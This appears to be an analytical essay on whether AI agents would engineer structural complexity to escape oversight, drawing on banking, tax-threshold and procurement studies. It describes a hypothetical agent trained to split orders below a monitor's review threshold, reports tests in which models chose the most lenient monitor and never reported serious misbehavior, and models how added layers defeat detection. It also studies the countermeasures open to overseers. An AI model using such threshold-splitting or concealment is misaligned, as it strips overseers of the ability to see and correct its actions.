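# Whether Autonomous AI Agents Would Build Complex Structures to Escape Oversight

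## Oversight, monitorability and structural complexity

Overseeing an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own, requires being able to tell what it is doing. Banks, companies and tax planners have been overseen for much longer, and some learned to reduce what their overseers could see by restructuring their affairs without changing the underlying business. Whether AI agents would do the same is an open question, and much of the evidence comes from finance.

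A hypothetical lender has $600 million in loans to property developers, including $240 million to a single developer. The law requires any company with more than $100 million in loans to file a yearly report naming every borrower who owes it more than $25 million. If one company holds all the loans, its report shows the regulator that two fifths of the money depends on one borrower, and the regulator knows which company's board to contact. Suppose the owner instead splits the loans equally among twelve companies, three in each of four countries. Each company then has $50 million in loans, including $20 million to the developer, and none has to file a report. The regulator in any one country can find three small lenders in the company register, but nothing connects them unless the register also lists the beneficial owner (the person who ultimately owns or controls a company). Nobody has lied,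 but the developer still owes $240 million in total, which the owner will lose if the developer fails.

The owner in this example is an agent, meaning a person, firm or AI system that chooses actions to achieve a goal. The regulator is an overseer, meaning whoever checks an agent's conduct and can correct or punish it. An auditor can also be an overseer, as can a program that watches another program. Monitorability fell when one company became twelve. Monitorability is how likely an overseer with a given budget is to notice and understand conduct it would object to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses the word in nearly the same sense. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it works as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Evidence & Trends in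 AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as monitorable to the extent that it can be caught.

The budget matters because a regulator with unlimited staff could reconstruct the whole loan book from the twelve sets of accounts. Suppose the four countries pool their registers, which list 1,000 small lenders, and an inspector opens 100 files a year at random. The chance of opening at least one of the twelve is about 72 percent, but that file would look like any other small lender's. To add up the developer's debts, the inspector would have to draw all twelve in the same year, which has a chance of less than one in a trillion. Real inspectors follow leads, and a register of beneficial owners would reduce the job to one search. Monitorability therefore depends as much on the overseer's tools as on the agent's arrangements.

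Structural complexity is the number and variety of parts, links and governing rules in the arrangement through which an agent acts. It is easier to define than to measure. Cetorelli and Goldberg (2014), in *Measures of Global Bank Complexity*, studied 170 banking groups and found no single accepted metric. They separate organizational complexity (the number of affiliates, their geographic spread and the layers of ownership linking them) from business complexity, the range of activities inside the group. Affiliate counts rose with a bank's size, but the other measures were not closely related to it. Carmassi and Herring (2016), in *The Corporate Complexity of Global Systemically Important Banks*, counted majority-owned subsidiaries and found that the average across 29 of the world's largest banks rose from 500 in 2002 to about 1,000 in 2013. This count is weakest for structures built to avoid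 being counted. It probably misses many of the vehicles that banks use to package and sell loans, because sponsors often kept their voting rights below the level at which they would have had to report the vehicle as their own.

### Three ways of adding structure

Fragmentation means dividing one activity into parts that overseers measure or supervise separately. It works best against threshold rules, which apply only above a stated size, amount or share, like the $100 million limit in the lending example.

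An agent can also invent an instrument that the rules do not cover, or that they regulate less strictly than the one it replaces. *The Law of Two Prices* (Partnoy, 2019) gives the example of a bank that holds a $100 share. If capital rules add a cost of 1 percent, the share costs the bank $101. A derivative contract with the same gains and losses costs $100.50 if the rules add only half a percent. Many such instruments need a special purpose entity, a company that a sponsor creates for one narrow task, often to hold assets or debts separately from the sponsor's own.

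A jurisdictional split places parts of one activity under different authorities. In 2008, traders in the London office of a subsidiary of the American insurer AIG brought the parent company close to failure. Riles (2016) recounts in *Managing Regulatory Arbitrage* that their trading was largely beyond the reach of US regulators, and that American taxpayers were left responsible for $182 billion. The standard remedy is consolidated supervision, in which one lead authority supervises a whole corporate group. Some legal scholars expect the splits to go further with algorithmic entities, which are legal entities controlled by software rather than by any human.

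AI models have already shown a preference for lenient overseers. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes tests that gave models channels for reporting their own misbehavior to a monitor. The models rarely used these channels, never reported high-severity misbehavior, and systematically picked the least strict monitor available. They preferred an AI monitor to a human one because they perceived it as the most lenient. Choosing a monitor from a list is much simpler than founding companies in four countries, but the same preference makes a lax jurisdiction attractive.

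### Regulatory arbitrage and its neighbors

Much of this conduct is usually called regulatory arbitrage. The legal scholar Victor Fleischer defined it in 2010 as "the manipulation of the structure of a deal" to exploit "a gap between the economic substance of a transaction and its regulatory treatment". *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) quotes this definition and Fleischer's example of a company that would be best governed under Delaware law but incorporates in Bermuda to save tax. Fleischer's abstract, reproduced in *Fleischer* (TaxProf Blog, 2010), adds the condition that the restructuring must not unduly alter the deal's underlying economics.

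A case that Carmassi and Herring retell from a 2011 report meets the condition almost perfectly. A large bank moved billions in troubled mortgage securities into a new company in the Cayman Islands. Outside investors put up equity worth 3.5 percent of the assets, which was enough for the company to count as separate under the accounting rules. The bank lent the company the other 96.5 percent and guaranteed the outside investors against loss. The bank kept nearly all the risk, but it avoided a loss reserve and a rise in its capital requirement, and it booked a large tax loss.

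Arbitrage lowers the cost of a rule, which is different from reducing what an overseer can see. The Bermuda company lowers the cost but hides hardly anything, since it adds no parts and anyone can look up where it is incorporated. The Cayman company did both. Fleischer thinks the two often occur together, and criticizes arbitrage in the paper's abstract for creating a lack of transparency and accountability. But arbitrage does not by definition reduce what an overseer can see, so whether it does depends on the facts of each case.

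Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, an article in the William & Mary Business Law Review, objects that commentators have stretched the term "regulatory arbitrage" until, for some, it covers all legal avoidance in history. Murray traces the term to discussions of offshore finance in the era of deregulation, and argues that the broad usage hides this origin and encourages the fatalist view that all regulation is futile. Murray's earlier thesis, *White shoes in gray areas* (2025), adds that using a noun in place of a verb makes avoidance look like a natural event and hides the people who profit from it. Pollman, by contrast, suggests that technical definitions perhaps matter less than the general idea of circumvention. Murray's caution seems more useful for questions about oversight, because the broad usage groups the Cayman bank with a firm that lawfully avoids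 a pollution rule by closing a factory the rule made unprofitable, even though the closure stops the pollution.

Illegal evasion breaks a rule, while arbitrage complies with its letter. The owner of the twelve lenders would commit evasion by filing a false statement of ownership. The boundary depends on the law, however. Some countries have a substance-over-form rule, which judges an arrangement by its economic effect rather than its legal form. Under such a rule, the twelve companies could count as one lender, and the missing report would be an offense. Pollman notes that the legal scholar Leo Katz coined the word "avoision" for conduct that is hard to place on either side of the boundary. Partnoy wants scholars to stop describing regulatory arbitrage as "perfectly legal" and to examine whether the people involved reasonably believed their transaction deserved the lighter treatment.

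Useful innovation is harder to separate from avoidance, because a wish to avoid a rule can produce something new and good. Pollman cites work on crops that breeders developed through induced mutation, which spared them the stricter rules on genetic modification. In 2026 American officials and senators were arguing over deals in which a technology firm licenses a start-up's technology and hires its staff without buying the company. The acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division called them a "red flag" for sidestepping merger review. ICLE (2026), a law-and-economics policy center, agreed that skepticism about regulatory arbitrage makes sense but argued against applying it to these deals. Fleischer's condition helps a little, because the gap between substance and legal treatment is smaller than it looks if the new form changes what people get. It does not settle a case in which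 the deal does something useful and also escapes review.

Hiding the content of a message or of a model's reasoning is another separate problem. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and overseers can read this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of bad intent. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend investing in the method but warn that it may be fragile. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, score the text on legibility (whether a human can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning a human would need to produce the same output). If an AI agent ran each of the twelve lenders and wrote honest, complete notes about its own $50 million, every set of notes would score well on both measures, but the $240 million debt would not appear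 in any of them.

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from May 2026, lists internal activations, chain of thought, external actions and communication between agents as distinct surfaces for oversight. Structural complexity mainly affects oversight of external actions. Overseers may soon have to rely more on that surface, since Taylor and colleagues reported in December 2026 that many of the properties that make AI agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

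### How complexity comes about

Engineered complexity is structural complexity that exists because it lowers monitorability. The term includes structures that somebody planned in order to hide, and structures that survived because conduct inside them went unpunished, which amounts to a reward. It excludes structures whose complexity is a by-product of some useful purpose.

Carmassi and Herring's survey of why banks have so many subsidiaries describes some that were planned and others that accumulated by accident. Banks sometimes create an entity to escape disclosure laws or the duty to consolidate its accounts, and some may have found it useful to look too complex to fail. Other subsidiaries are left over from acquisitions, because merging companies takes money and management time. JPMorgan Chase had 1,569 subsidiaries at the end of 2003 and 3,406 a year later, after buying Bank One. Some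 of the growth may come from carelessness, since founding a new entity can be easier than finding an existing one that would do. Carmassi and Herring found that the biggest banks had 2.6 times as many subsidiaries as the biggest non-financial firms. They attribute the difference mainly to regulation, since taxes are broadly similar for both groups. But we can't tell from that figure how many of the extra companies exist because regulators demanded them and how many exist to lighten the regulators' demands.

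An AI agent can learn to hide rule-breaking without planning to, if hiding is rewarded. Suppose a firm starts with 100 arrangements that its auditor can easily follow and 100 that the auditor can't, and each contains a profitable breach of some rule. Every year the auditor finds and closes half of the remaining clear arrangements and a tenth of the remaining opaque ones. After five years, about 3 clear arrangements and 59 opaque ones are left, even though nobody at the firm preferred opaque arrangements. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more of the behavior that earns reward, can have the same effect on an AI agent over many thousands of attempts. The result would be a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score.

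### Two hard cases

New Zealand requires many foreign banks to operate through a local company. In 2004 the Australian bank Westpac, which had operated there as a branch for 143 years, announced that it would form a local company. It had spent twelve months looking for an alternative with the central bank, which rejected its proposal. According to the law firm Russell McVeagh, the country's four largest retail banks are now all subsidiaries of Australian banks. A draft of the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Deposit Takers (Incorporation outside New Zealand) Standard 2027* keeps local incorporation as the default.

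A bank that complies with the rules of many countries ends up with many subsidiaries, which may well weaken oversight of the whole group. *The Janus Face of Bank Geographic Complexity* (2020), a study of 96 global bank holding companies, found that groups with more complex geographic networks absorbed local shocks better, but that prudential regulation (the rules meant to keep banks sound) had less effect on them. Even so, this complexity is not engineered, since the New Zealand company would exist even if it hid nothing. It probably makes the bank easier for the New Zealand overseer to monitor, because there is now a local board to question. Chetwin, in *The Reserve Bank's local-incorporation policy*, presents the requirement as a key part of managing the risks of hosting foreign banks.

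The verdict covers the company's existence, not everything the bank later does with it. If the bank starts booking Australian loans in Wellington because the Australian supervisor will not look there, that link is engineered even though the company itself is not. A worse problem arises when a subsidiary both saves tax and hides losses, and either benefit alone would have justified it. The subsidiary would exist even without the hiding, so a simple counterfactual test would not count it as engineered, which seems wrong. Counting any structure to which hiding contributed would include this subsidiary, but it would also include a small part of nearly every large bank. It is probably better to treat engineered complexity as a matter of degree.

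The trained agent is a harder case. Suppose an AI agent buys supplies for a company. During training, a monitor examines every order above $10,000 and cuts the agent's reward if it objects. Sometimes the agent happens to split a large purchase among several vendors, so that each order falls below the limit. The monitor doesn't examine these orders, and the reward stays high. After enough training, the agent splits orders routinely. Its written reasoning, if it mentions the practice, describes it as the normal way to place an order, and nothing inside the agent represents the monitor or the limit.

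This fits the definition of engineered complexity because the splitting persists as a result of having lowered monitorability. The agent need not know this, just as a moth need not know that its bark-colored wings persist because birds overlook them. It is a fair objection that "engineered" is a poor word for something no one intended. This matters for assigning blame, since Partnoy's test depends on what the decision-makers reasonably believed, and the agent has no such beliefs to examine. It matters much less for oversight, because the company loses sight of its spending just as it would with a dishonest buyer.

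A second agent might split its orders in the same way because small orders arrived sooner and earned reward for that, with the monitor playing no part. Under this definition, its complexity would be incidental. This makes the definition hard to apply, because the two agents could place identical orders and write identical reasoning. Only their training histories, or an experiment that changes what the monitor can add up, would distinguish them.

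## When an agent gains by adding complexity

The lender who replaced one company with twelve gained by it, because the regulator lost sight of a $240 million debt. For an AI agent to gain in the same way, five things have to be true:

1. The agent wants something that its overseer would stop.
2. Added structure makes the overseer less likely to detect it.
3. The structure costs the agent less than it saves.
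4. The agent is able to build the structure and keep it working.
5. The overseer does not respond by treating complexity itself as suspect.

An agent in that position benefits from complexity, but it still has to arrive at the right structure, either by planning it or because training happened to reward it. Any of the premises can be false, and the last is probably the easiest for an overseer to make false.

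### A reason to avoid the overseer

The purchasing agent described earlier had no hostile aims toward its company, but it still gained by splitting large orders because a monitor objected to some of them. Developers train AI models to follow instructions, and an agent that wants exactly what its overseer wants has nothing to hide. That would remove the incentive to add complexity only if training were perfect and overseers never made mistakes.

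An overseer's mistakes can give even a harmless agent a reason to add complexity. *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex* (Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco, 2023) models a designer who proposes a product to a buyer. The designer secretly chooses the product's quality, good or bad, and how complex to make it. The buyer wants only good products, but the designer earns more from selling a bad one. Complexity raises the error rate of the buyer's inspection, which ranges from zero to one half (no better than a coin toss). If the buyer could inspect a simple product perfectly, designers would make only good, simple products. But if every inspection carries some risk of error, the designer of a good product may prefer to make it complex, because a buyer who already trusts the designer and can't learn much by inspecting will accept the product without inspecting it.

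Suppose a company approves its agent's plans unless a review finds fault, and the review wrongly faults one sound plan in twenty. An agent with a sound plan is more likely to get it approved if the plan is too complex to review. The argument therefore needs to assume only that the agent wants something the overseer might stop, rightly or wrongly. When harmless agents write overly complex plans, a harmful agent that does the same is also harder to notice.

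### Whether more structure hides more

Each part added to a structure leaves more traces. Each of the twelve lenders has a registration, a bank account and probably an accountant. If each had a 5 percent chance of producing a whistleblower in a given year, the chance of at least one would be 46 percent. Whistleblowers are less of a risk for AI agents that run companies without staff, since nobody inside can talk. A computer could also read all twelve sets of accounts in seconds, but that helps only if it can find the pattern.

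Some patterns may be undetectable in practice. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) describes a way of tampering with financial products that no realistic buyer could detect in advance, even if every transaction took place on a public exchange. The argument starts from problems that are easy to set but hard to solve. For example, it is easy to multiply 7,019 by 5,683 to get 39,888,977, but recovering the two factors takes much longer, and the difficulty grows quickly with the number of digits.

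The seller in the model holds loans from N classes. A class might be mortgages from one state to borrowers with similar credit scores. In most classes, each loan has an even chance of default. A few classes are lemons, in which every loan defaults, and only the seller knows which they are. The seller packs the loans into M products of D loans each. A product pays a fixed sum unless defaults among its loans exceed a threshold, in which case it pays nothing.

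An honest seller assigns loans to products at random, so the lemons spread out and hardly affect any one product. A dishonest seller picks some of the products and puts extra lemons into them, and Arora and colleagues call these overloaded products a booby trap. The number of extra lemons needed in each one is only a small multiple of the square root of the number of loans in the product. For example, take a product with 100 loans that fails if more than 60 of them default. If every loan has an even chance of defaulting, the product fails less than 2 percent of the time. If 20 of the loans are lemons that are certain to default and the rest still have an even chance, it fails about 46 percent of the time.

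A buyer with unlimited computing power would check every possible set of lemon classes to see whether any group of products contained too many of them. With 100 classes, 10 of them lemons, there are about 17 trillion possible sets. Finding the trap amounts to finding an unusually dense cluster of links hidden in a large random network. Arora and colleagues assume that no algorithm can do this in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

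The damage depends heavily on the type of product. If the seller sold the loans directly, n lemon classes would cost buyers n. With 100,000 classes and 10,000 products of 2,500 loans each, the paper's formulas, leaving out constant factors, give a cost of about 0.2n for untampered all-or-nothing products and 3.2n for tampered ones, so buyers lose more on the tampered products than they would on the loans themselves. Most real products of this kind instead pay out in slices, with a junior slice that absorbs the first losses. If buyers hold only the senior slice, the figures are 0.004n and 0.063n. Tampering then multiplies the loss by about sixteen, but buyers still lose far less than they would on the loans.

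All of this depends on the assumption about hidden clusters, which nobody has proved. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted a better-known assumption of the same general kind, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how long certain logic problems take to solve. According to Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026), the company also published a computer-checkable version of the proof. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is separate from the hidden-cluster assumption. *A Note on Approximability of Densest At-Least-k-Subgraph* (2026) lists it alongside the planted clique hypothesis, a relative of the hidden-cluster assumption. The planted clique hypothesis states that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell a random network from one that contains a hidden, fully connected group. In November, Ghosal, Hair and colleagues based an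 encryption scheme partly on a version of it in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026). They report that a variant of the hidden-cluster assumption has withstood one broad class of algorithms, but that nobody yet knows how to derive it from planted clique.

However, overseers can avoid the hard problem by making the seller disclose which classes are lemons. Anyone who knows this can find the trap by counting, so disclosure would help more than a faster computer. Arora and colleagues also show that tamperproof designs exist in their simple setting. It is less clear whether AI agents would encounter such clean problems outside finance. Still, the model shows that publishing every part of an arrangement is not always enough to make it monitorable.

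### What a layer costs

Adding structure to hide a forbidden act benefits an agent only up to a point, as a simple model with invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose the act is worth 100 to the agent. If the overseer detects the act, the agent keeps the 100 but pays a fine of 400. The chance of detection is one half if the agent does nothing to hide the act. The agent can add layers of structure, such as companies that stand between it and the act. Each layer halves the chance of detection and costs 10. With n layers, the agent's expected payoff is 100 − 200/2ⁿ − 10n.

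| Layers | Chance of detection | Expected fine | Payoff if a layer costs 10 | Payoff if a layer costs 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 200 | −100 | −100 |
| 1 | 25% | 100 | −10 | −25 |
| 2 | 12.5% | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| 3 | 6.25% | 25 | 45 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.125% | 12.5 | 47.5 | −12.5 |
| 5 | 1.5625% | 6.25 | 43.75 | −31.25 |

Without layers, the fine deters the agent because the act would lose it 100 on average. At a cost of 10 per layer, four layers turn that loss into an average profit of 47.5. A fifth would save only 6.25 in expected fines, so a gain-seeking agent stops at four. It would still make about 44 on average if it had to give back the 100 whenever the overseer caught it.

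Larger fines are a poor remedy. Doubling the fine to 800 lowers the agent's best payoff only from 47.5 to 37.5, because the agent adds a fifth layer, which halves the chance of detection and offsets the increase. Each further doubling costs the agent only another 10. The overseer would need a fine of 10,240 to remove all the profit by fines alone, which is more than 25 times the original fine and about 100 times what the act is worth. Many offenders couldn't pay that much. Raising the cost of a layer works much better. If the law raised it to 25, perhaps through registration duties, the agent could only break even.

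AI could instead lower the cost of a layer. An agent that drafts its own contracts and keeps its own books may pay very little for one more company. If a layer cost 1, the agent would add seven and make about 91. The fine needed to deter it would then be a 1 followed by 30 zeros, which mainly shows that the assumption that every new layer halves the chance of detection shouldn't be taken literally. Real overseers sometimes get an anonymous tip or stumble on a document, and more layers may do little to prevent that. If such luck alone gave the overseer a 25 percent chance of detection, the original fine of 400 would remove the profit, however cheap the layers were.

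### Building the structure and keeping it working

Complexity also hinders the agent that creates it. Pollman retells an example from the early years of online music. Napster, a file-sharing service, collapsed under legal pressure. The designers of its successor, Gnutella, left out nearly all intermediaries, so that nobody owned or controlled the network. The network avoided legal liability but was unstable and performed badly. Kazaa, part of the next generation, restored some hierarchy so that it could work at scale.

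The layer model can include this kind of risk. Suppose each layer has a 5 percent chance of a failure that loses the whole gain, such as a missed filing or a payment to the wrong account. The agent then does best with three layers and makes 31 instead of 47.5. If the failure rate per layer rises above roughly 18 percent, the agent gains nothing by adding layers.

Failures may become more likely as an agent adds parts, because the parts have to work together. Twelve companies form 66 pairs, and any pair that trades or lends has to keep matching records. An AI agent that puts twelve other agents in charge of the companies has to tell each one enough to do its job and notice when one misunderstands. Carmassi and Herring's remarks on careless growth imply that even banks may lose track of what they own.

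Keeping records creates a different problem for an agent with something to hide. The owner of the twelve lenders needs a list of them, and an AI agent would probably need a similar file or message log. An overseer who found that record could quickly add up the developer's debts. An agent that keeps no record is safer from discovery but more likely to lose track of its own assets.

These difficulties may not protect overseers for long. AI agents will probably get better at bookkeeping and coordination, which are routine work for software. Training also gives some assurance that the structures it produces work, because an arrangement that kept failing would have earned little reward. An agent can also use such a structure without having to remember a plan, as the agent that learned to split its orders does.

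### What a suspicious overseer can do

The simplest response to concealment is to check more often. Suppose the chance of detection with no layers is 50 percent in the layer model because the overseer checks half of all arrangements and always finds the act in those it checks. Checking every arrangement would double the chance of detection, which has the same effect as doubling the fine. The agent would add a fifth layer and still make 37.5.

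Deeper checks can remove the agent's gain from the act, however many layers it adds. If each layer adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a full audit, which takes the whole arrangement apart and always finds the act, the payoffs for zero to five layers become −100, −25, −5, −11, −30 and −55. The agent then does best not to commit the act. An increase of about 4.3 points per layer is enough to remove the gain at any number of layers. The threshold is 10 points if a full audit replaces the ordinary check and succeeds only half the time. Making layers easier to add hardly helps the agent, since an increase of 6.9 points per layer is enough even if adding a layer takes only 1 off the payoff.

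Honest firms would bear much of the burden. If each layer adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a full audit, a bank with ten layers for ordinary reasons would face one half the time. A regulator might have required some of those layers, such as the local companies that foreign banks run in New Zealand. An overseer could exclude required layers from the count, but would still have to decide which of the others have a good explanation.

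Overseers may not become suspicious of complexity without prompting, even if they are fully rational. Economists have long argued that rational buyers eventually stop buying what they don't understand, so complexity should deceive only the naive. But Asriyan and colleagues describe a fully rational buyer who can see how complex a product is and still can't tell whether the designer made it complex or it was bound to be. Complexity is then weak evidence of bad intent, and much depends on what the buyer would do without inspecting the product.

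Suppose an overseer believes that 90 percent of proposals are good and accepts any proposal that is more likely good than bad. If reviews have a 5 percent error rate, an unfavorable review lowers the chance that a proposal is good to 32 percent, and the overseer rejects it. Once the error rate passes 10 percent, an unfavorable review no longer outweighs the overseer's trust, and every proposal gets through. An agent with a bad proposal therefore has every reason to make reviews less accurate. An overseer who believes that only 10 percent of proposals are good behaves in the opposite way. Above the same 10 percent error rate, even a favorable review isn't enough, and the overseer rejects everything. (These figures ignore anything that complexity itself reveals.)

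Asriyan and colleagues find that designers make all products complex, good and bad, when the buyer is trusting enough. When the buyer is distrustful enough, they make all products simple, and the designer of a bad product hopes that the inspection will mistake it for a good one. Good products are simpler than bad ones only at intermediate levels of trust. An overseer who rejects whatever it can't understand would remove most of the reward for complexity, but it shouldn't assume that the simple proposals it receives are sound.

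An overseer who has alternatives can more easily reject what an agent offers. In the same model, a buyer with a poor fallback gets products that are worse on average and more complex, while competition among designers makes products better and simpler. A company that relies on one AI agent, and no longer employs anyone who could do the work, has neither a good fallback nor competing designers. A few designers who share the buyer's interests don't necessarily raise average quality, because the others respond by making bad products more often. Quality improves only once there are enough of these trustworthy designers, and complexity then increases too.

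In an earlier model, competition has the opposite effect. *Strategic price complexity in retail financial markets* (Carlin, 2009) describes firms that sell identical products and choose how complicated to make their prices. Complicated prices keep some consumers from learning what the market offers, so the firms can charge more than their costs, and prices may even rise as more firms enter. Asriyan and colleagues explain that complexity in models like this makes competing products harder to compare, whereas in theirs it affects only what the buyer learns about the product on offer. Overseers of AI agents could face either situation. Competition between agents should help an overseer who judges each proposal separately and can reject it, but it may do harm if the overseer has to compare hundreds of proposals in an afternoon.

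That has a remedy too. *Spurious complexity and common standards in markets for consumer goods* (Gaudeul and Sugden, 2009) models consumers who limit themselves to the options they can compare most easily, which works against needless complexity. An overseer could similarly approve only plans in a standard format, though the format would need regular revision. *The problem of regulatory arbitrage* (Marjosola, 2021) treats avoidance as a hazard of the bargain between a regulator and the firms it supervises, which can never cover every case, and concludes that supervision has to adapt to new avoidance strategies after they appear. Until it adapts, the agent is ahead, possibly for a long time. A lag of this kind in retail finance, where investors' sophistication had fallen behind growing complexity, motivated the model of investor learning in *Obfuscation, Learning, and the Evolution of Investor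 Sophistication* (Carlin and Manso, 2009).

### Why there isn't more arbitrage already

Gaps between laws are common, but companies leave many unexploited. To explain why, Pollman starts with five constraints that Fleischer identified in 2010 and adds three. All eight developed around firms run by people, so some may not constrain AI agents.

AI agents would probably weaken transaction costs more than any other constraint. Fleischer includes the costs of finding partners, bargaining with them, dealing with people who know more about the deal, and monitoring them afterwards. A structure that saves on regulation often raises these costs, which is why so many sophisticated deals don't use the structure with the lowest regulatory costs. An AI agent can search and draft for almost nothing, but it can't so easily remove costs that come from other people's caution. For example, a bank may well refuse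 to open an account for the ninth company in a chain.

The legal constraint should hold up better. It consists of anti-avoidance rules, provisions that look through a structure to what lies behind it, and tests of economic substance. A court can apply these to whoever owns the agent. Rules that depend on a transaction's purpose are more vulnerable, because an agent that learned a structure by trial and error may have had no provable purpose.

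Fleischer's professional and ethical constraints both work through lawyers, who have reputations to protect and sometimes moral objections. Fleischer doubted that either constraint matters much in practice and wrote that the question "almost seems quaint". The legal scholar Jordan Barry argued in 2011 that professional constraints at least move deals from one structure to another. Replacing the lawyer with software would remove both constraints unless developers trained the software to refuse. Training could make the ethical constraint stronger than it is among lawyers, because every copy of the model would refuse and nobody could shop around for one that would agree. But a trick that got past the refusal would also work on every copy.

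The political constraint comes from a company's long relationship with government. A firm that will need approval for its next merger doesn't want to lose goodwill over an aggressive tax scheme. An AI agent that exists for a single task has no future dealings with government to protect, but its owner might. The constraint still applies as long as the owner knows what the agent is doing.

Pollman's first addition is social license, meaning the public's acceptance of a business. In 2017 London's transport authority declined to renew Uber's license. Its reasons included Greyball, software that some Uber companies had used elsewhere to evade regulators. Uber won an appeal in 2018, but only after agreeing to share traffic data and accept an independent board for its British operations. The court also gave it a shorter license than normal. Pollman points out that the public can react only to arbitrage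 it can see. Social license is therefore weakest against structures that exist to hide something. AI agents working through thousands of small, dull transactions would weaken it further.

A company that moves for better laws may also have to give up skilled workers, investors and cities that its executives like. Many cities offered Amazon lucrative deals for its second headquarters, but it chose sites near Washington and New York, two of the most expensive areas in the country, though it soon dropped the New York site after a public outcry. AI agents don't need attractive neighborhoods or nearby colleagues, but they do need computing power, bank accounts and contracts that a court will enforce, so they can't simply move to wherever the rules are weakest.

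Companies sometimes find it more useful to change a law than to avoid it. Uber took advantage of unclear employment law, but taxi laws blocked its business in so many cities that it set out to change them. Pollman and Barry call this regulatory entrepreneurship. Few AI agents can lobby anyone, so avoidance is the obvious way around an inconvenient rule. Their overseers could give them an alternative by letting them ask for exceptions. A purchasing agent that can get a $15,000 order approved within the hour has much less to gain from splitting it into smaller ones.

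## Splitting activity into pieces

A purchasing agent gains by splitting a $15,000 order only because its monitor checks orders one at a time. Splitting makes activity harder to monitor in two ways. Each piece can fall below the threshold for review, or different overseers can each review one piece while nobody sees the total. Both happened with the twelve lenders in the first example.

Suppose a tax applies only to firms with a yearly turnover above 100. A firm with a turnover of 450 owes the tax, but if its owner splits it into five firms with a turnover of 90 each, none of them owes it. Four firms would not be enough, because each would have a turnover of 112.5. If the tax is a tenth of turnover, the owner avoids 45 a year in tax, so the split saves money as long as each of the four extra firms costs less than 11.25 a year to run.

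A tax office that knows who owns each firm can undo this by adding up turnover by owner, which takes one pass through the register and gives the total of 450. Without the owners' names, the office has to look for firms that seem to belong together, and the number of pairs to compare grows much faster than the number of firms. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n firms, which makes 10 for five firms and 4,950 for a hundred. If the owner's five firms are among that hundred, only 10 of the 4,950 pairs connect them. Finding any one of those 10 reveals a combined turnover of 180, which is over the threshold, and four links can be enough to join all five firms.

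Computers can easily make the comparisons, but unrelated firms often share an accountant or an office building. If one unrelated pair in a thousand looks connected, a register of a hundred firms produces about five false matches alongside the ten real ones, and a register of a million firms produces about 500 million false matches.

### Companies, contracts and banks

Onji (2006), in *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds*, studied how corporate groups responded when Japan introduced a value-added tax in April 1989. The tax was 3 percent of a firm's sales, minus the tax it had already paid on its inputs. Firms with sales below 500 million yen (about $3.3 million) could instead assume that inputs made up 80 percent of sales and pay 0.6 percent of sales. A firm just under the limit whose inputs were really 65 percent of sales would owe about 5.25 million yen by the normal method and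 3 million by the simplified one, a saving of about $15,000 a year. A firm that grew past the limit lost this saving, but a firm with sales of nearly a billion yen could get it twice by splitting into two equal firms.

Onji compared the sales of roughly 15,000 companies in 1988 with those of a similar number in 1990. The density of companies at the threshold rose by 12.4 percent. The density fell among companies with sales of 570 to 990 million yen, roughly the range where splitting a company in two would bring both halves under the threshold. Changes in the companies' age, industry and other attributes explained only about a twentieth of the rise. Onji found no significant shift between 1998 and 2000, when there was no longer a threshold at 500 million yen.

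Firms that held back their growth could also change the distribution of company sizes, so Onji looked separately at 7,619 new subsidiaries of 1,842 parent companies. Onji estimates that the tax accounts for 10.7 to 12.7 percent of the companies founded between July 1988 and March 1991, depending on the method. Most of the reaction came within a year and a half. Gains of $10,000 to $25,000 a year per company were enough to prompt smaller groups to respond, but Onji found no significant effect among large ones. An economic boom in Japan also encouraged people to found companies of every kind, so Onji compared small new companies with large ones, which works only if the boom favored both equally.

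In November 1988, as the tax bill was passing the lower house, one trucking group founded a subsidiary with the same representative, telephone number and address as an existing one. Together the two had sales of 529 million yen, 29 million over the limit. Japanese law could treat a split-off company as part of its parent, but only under conditions on its financing, ownership and line of business that were easy to avoid. Here the group held less than half of the voting stock, and the new company was in a different industry category.

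The groups openly reported their subsidiaries to a survey that a Japanese publisher sold in print, and Onji took the data from there. The tax office had no rule requiring it to add the companies up. Onji's results are therefore good evidence that firms split readily when they benefit from staying under a threshold, but weaker evidence that they split to be harder to see.

The link to concealment is closer in Czech public procurement. A reform in July 2006 let officials invite five bidders of their choice, instead of holding an open competition, if they expected a contract to cost less than a set amount. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of procurement contracts*, looked for contracts bunched just below the new thresholds. Palguta (2016) includes an earlier version of the study, based on more than 45,000 contracts worth about $52 billion from 2005 to 2010. The method is to fit a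 smooth curve to the number of contracts at each value, leaving out a narrow band just below the threshold, and then count how many more contracts are in that band than the curve would predict. The excess was 581 contracts in construction, 501 in services and 282 in goods, together 11 percent of all contracts awarded under the simplified procedure. The bunching in goods and services began in the year of the reform, and the bunching in construction stayed at the legal limit even as inflation lowered the limit's real value.

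These figures measure manipulated estimates, and splitting a project is only one way to get a low estimate. The law already required officials to estimate the value of a whole project, not of each contract within it. But the cost standards they used were not binding, and firms could bid more than the estimate, so an official could also write down a lower number, which adding up the contracts would not correct.

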